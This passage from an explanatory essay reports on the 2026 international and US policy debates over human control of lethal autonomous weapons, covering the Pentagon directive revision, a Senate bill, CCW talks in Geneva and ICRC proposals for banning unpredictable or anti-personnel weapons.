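Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that Roff and Moyes already rule out pressing a button without "cognitive clarity or awareness", so new wording might reopen years of negotiation for little gain. An engaged officer may also be powerless, as when they watch the drone dive towards the school and can't stop it. And inspectors could check a limit on flight time much more easily than how hard an officer was thinking.

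### "Judgment" in Washington and "control" in Geneva

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The governments discussing these weapons in Geneva worked for some time with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in their working draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). According to ThePrint, the draft offered this as a way to ensure that weapons which find and attack targets by themselves comply with the law of war.

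The main difference is the word "control", which suggests that a commander can still affect what happens after launch. A commander can use judgement before launch without having any influence afterwards. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This resembles the tracking condition, although it does not address whether those intentions are good.

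The term "context-appropriate" narrows the difference between the Geneva phrase and the American one. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the talks, records the chair asking whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon picks its target. If so, the Geneva phrase would allow much of what the American one allows. Under both phrases, someone must also decide what is appropriate. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the American phrase has never had a clear definition.

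The US Air Force's targeting doctrine is more specific about what people do, but its approval and confirmation steps are hard to apply to a drone that picks its own target after launch.

### American rules under revision

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation. The 2023 text was still the published policy at that point.

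Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write much of the existing policy into law. Liang reports that the bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add several concrete requirements:

- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and end an attack.
- The weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control.
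- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The requirement for supervision could matter a great deal, because a drone that flies without a radio link, either because the enemy is jamming it or would detect its signals, has no obvious way to comply. The register could also show how often these weapons go wrong and whether their failures share a cause, information that most arguments about them lack.

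The bill would also make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This effectively requires technical predictability without using the term, and the 2023 directive already contains similar wording. However, the Pentagon's budget request would have cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

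The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, while banning autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive but lets it decide more of the content. Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's provisions.

Some of the senators' concern came from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September by two votes to one, although a court in California had found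 a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

A supplier's refusal can keep its model out of a weapon, but the Pentagon can buy a different model. Anthropic's terms on fully autonomous weapons also did not cover most decision-support systems. IANS reports that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

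### The September text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of experts from member governments agreed on the elements of a possible agreement.

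After years of failing to do so, the group agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system: a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks this leaves important questions open. The definition only requires the parts to operate together, so in a network where any of several sensors might guide a missile, it may be impossible to say in advance which sensors belong to the weapon. Sensors that aren't weapons themselves might then need a legal review.

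In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also says that "specific group of targets" in the definition means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the definition covers the weapon. The radar drone would therefore count as an autonomous weapon. This reading is very close to the American distinction between a particular formation of tanks and any tank of a certain model.

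The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the July draft required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The draft also called for traceability and explainability, so that people could reconstruct why a weapon had attacked something. This wording had been added to and removed from the text before. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that participants asked in January for similar language to be restored.

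According to IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day and had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed. They also removed a provision for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final text no longer mentions explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of weapons.

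Neither government explained its reasons to the Washington Post. Russia had said at the same talks in 2021 that limits on a weapon's use could make it more predictable, and the Pentagon checks whether its own weapons work as anticipated, so both governments seem to accept that predictability is useful. They may have been unwilling to let other states judge whether a particular weapon was predictable enough, especially since "predictable" can mean several things.

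International humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, so the deletion doesn't make unpredictable weapons lawful. The deleted words would have specified what states need to establish before using a weapon. Something similar may survive in the text, because in den Bosch told a later meeting that the text's measures for reducing risk depend on people being able to understand a weapon's "anticipated effects".

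The final text, which Italy, Turkey and Panama all accepted, still says that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, but states understand this requirement differently. Italy said that people can exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting. Turkey said that the wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply control in practice.

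### The November conference

In November 2026, the members of the convention met again for a review conference, where they had to decide what to do with this text. Many wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 halfway through the conference, up from the 76 that Human Rights Watch had counted in September. A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

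After an all-night session, the conference agreed on a weaker mandate. According to Anews, a group of experts will have two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the convention. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The experts could therefore meet their deadline with an instrument that is not legally binding.

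The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, reports that Russia led the opposition and used procedural objections to delay the talks from the first day, while American delegates looked for a compromise.

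Other countries are harder to classify. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. But it also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, and France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Turkey was clearer, telling the experts' group that their work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

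China supports negotiating a treaty "when the conditions are mature", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. It would ban only "unacceptable" weapons, which it described in a 2022 paper as weapons that are lethal, act without any human intervention, can't be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

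States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. They wouldn't need Russia's consent, but the treaty wouldn't bind Russia. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the cluster munitions treaty. A treaty without the main producers might still make these weapons less acceptable, but it wouldn't directly limit what those countries' armies use.

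### A ban on unpredictable weapons

After the conference, the ICRC again called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The ICRC (2026) would restrict other autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes a weapon as unpredictable if its design or the way it is used prevents its operator from predicting the outcome of using force.

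What such a ban would cover depends on how strictly states apply it. Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. A ban on any unpredictability would therefore cover every weapon that fits his definition. If states only required a weapon to behave as it did in tests, they would probably allow the radar drone to circle over the town for nine hours.

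The draft that the ICRC endorsed in August falls between these extremes. It would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon when its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The rule applies to each use of a weapon, so using the same drone could be lawful for half an hour over a hilltop but unlawful for nine hours over a town. A commander would still have to decide whether he needs a 97% or a 99% chance that his assessment holds. States could make this decision easier by agreeing on fixed limits for flight time and search area, although any single limit would be too strict in a desert and too loose in a city.

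The ban also wouldn't cover weapons that are predictably wrong, such as the drone that attacks every long covered load. For these cases, the ICRC wants another rule that would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can stop being military targets, as when a bus that carried soldiers in the morning is carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it. The rule would exclude a drone that targets farm trucks, however predictable it was, but would allow one that targets military radars, even if a radar might be behind a school. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text included this restriction, but the July draft left it out.

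The proposed ban on weapons that target people doesn't depend on measuring predictability. The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026) argues for returning to this ban. If an army agreed to share a weapon's target profile, an inspector could enforce the ban by checking whether the profile includes people.
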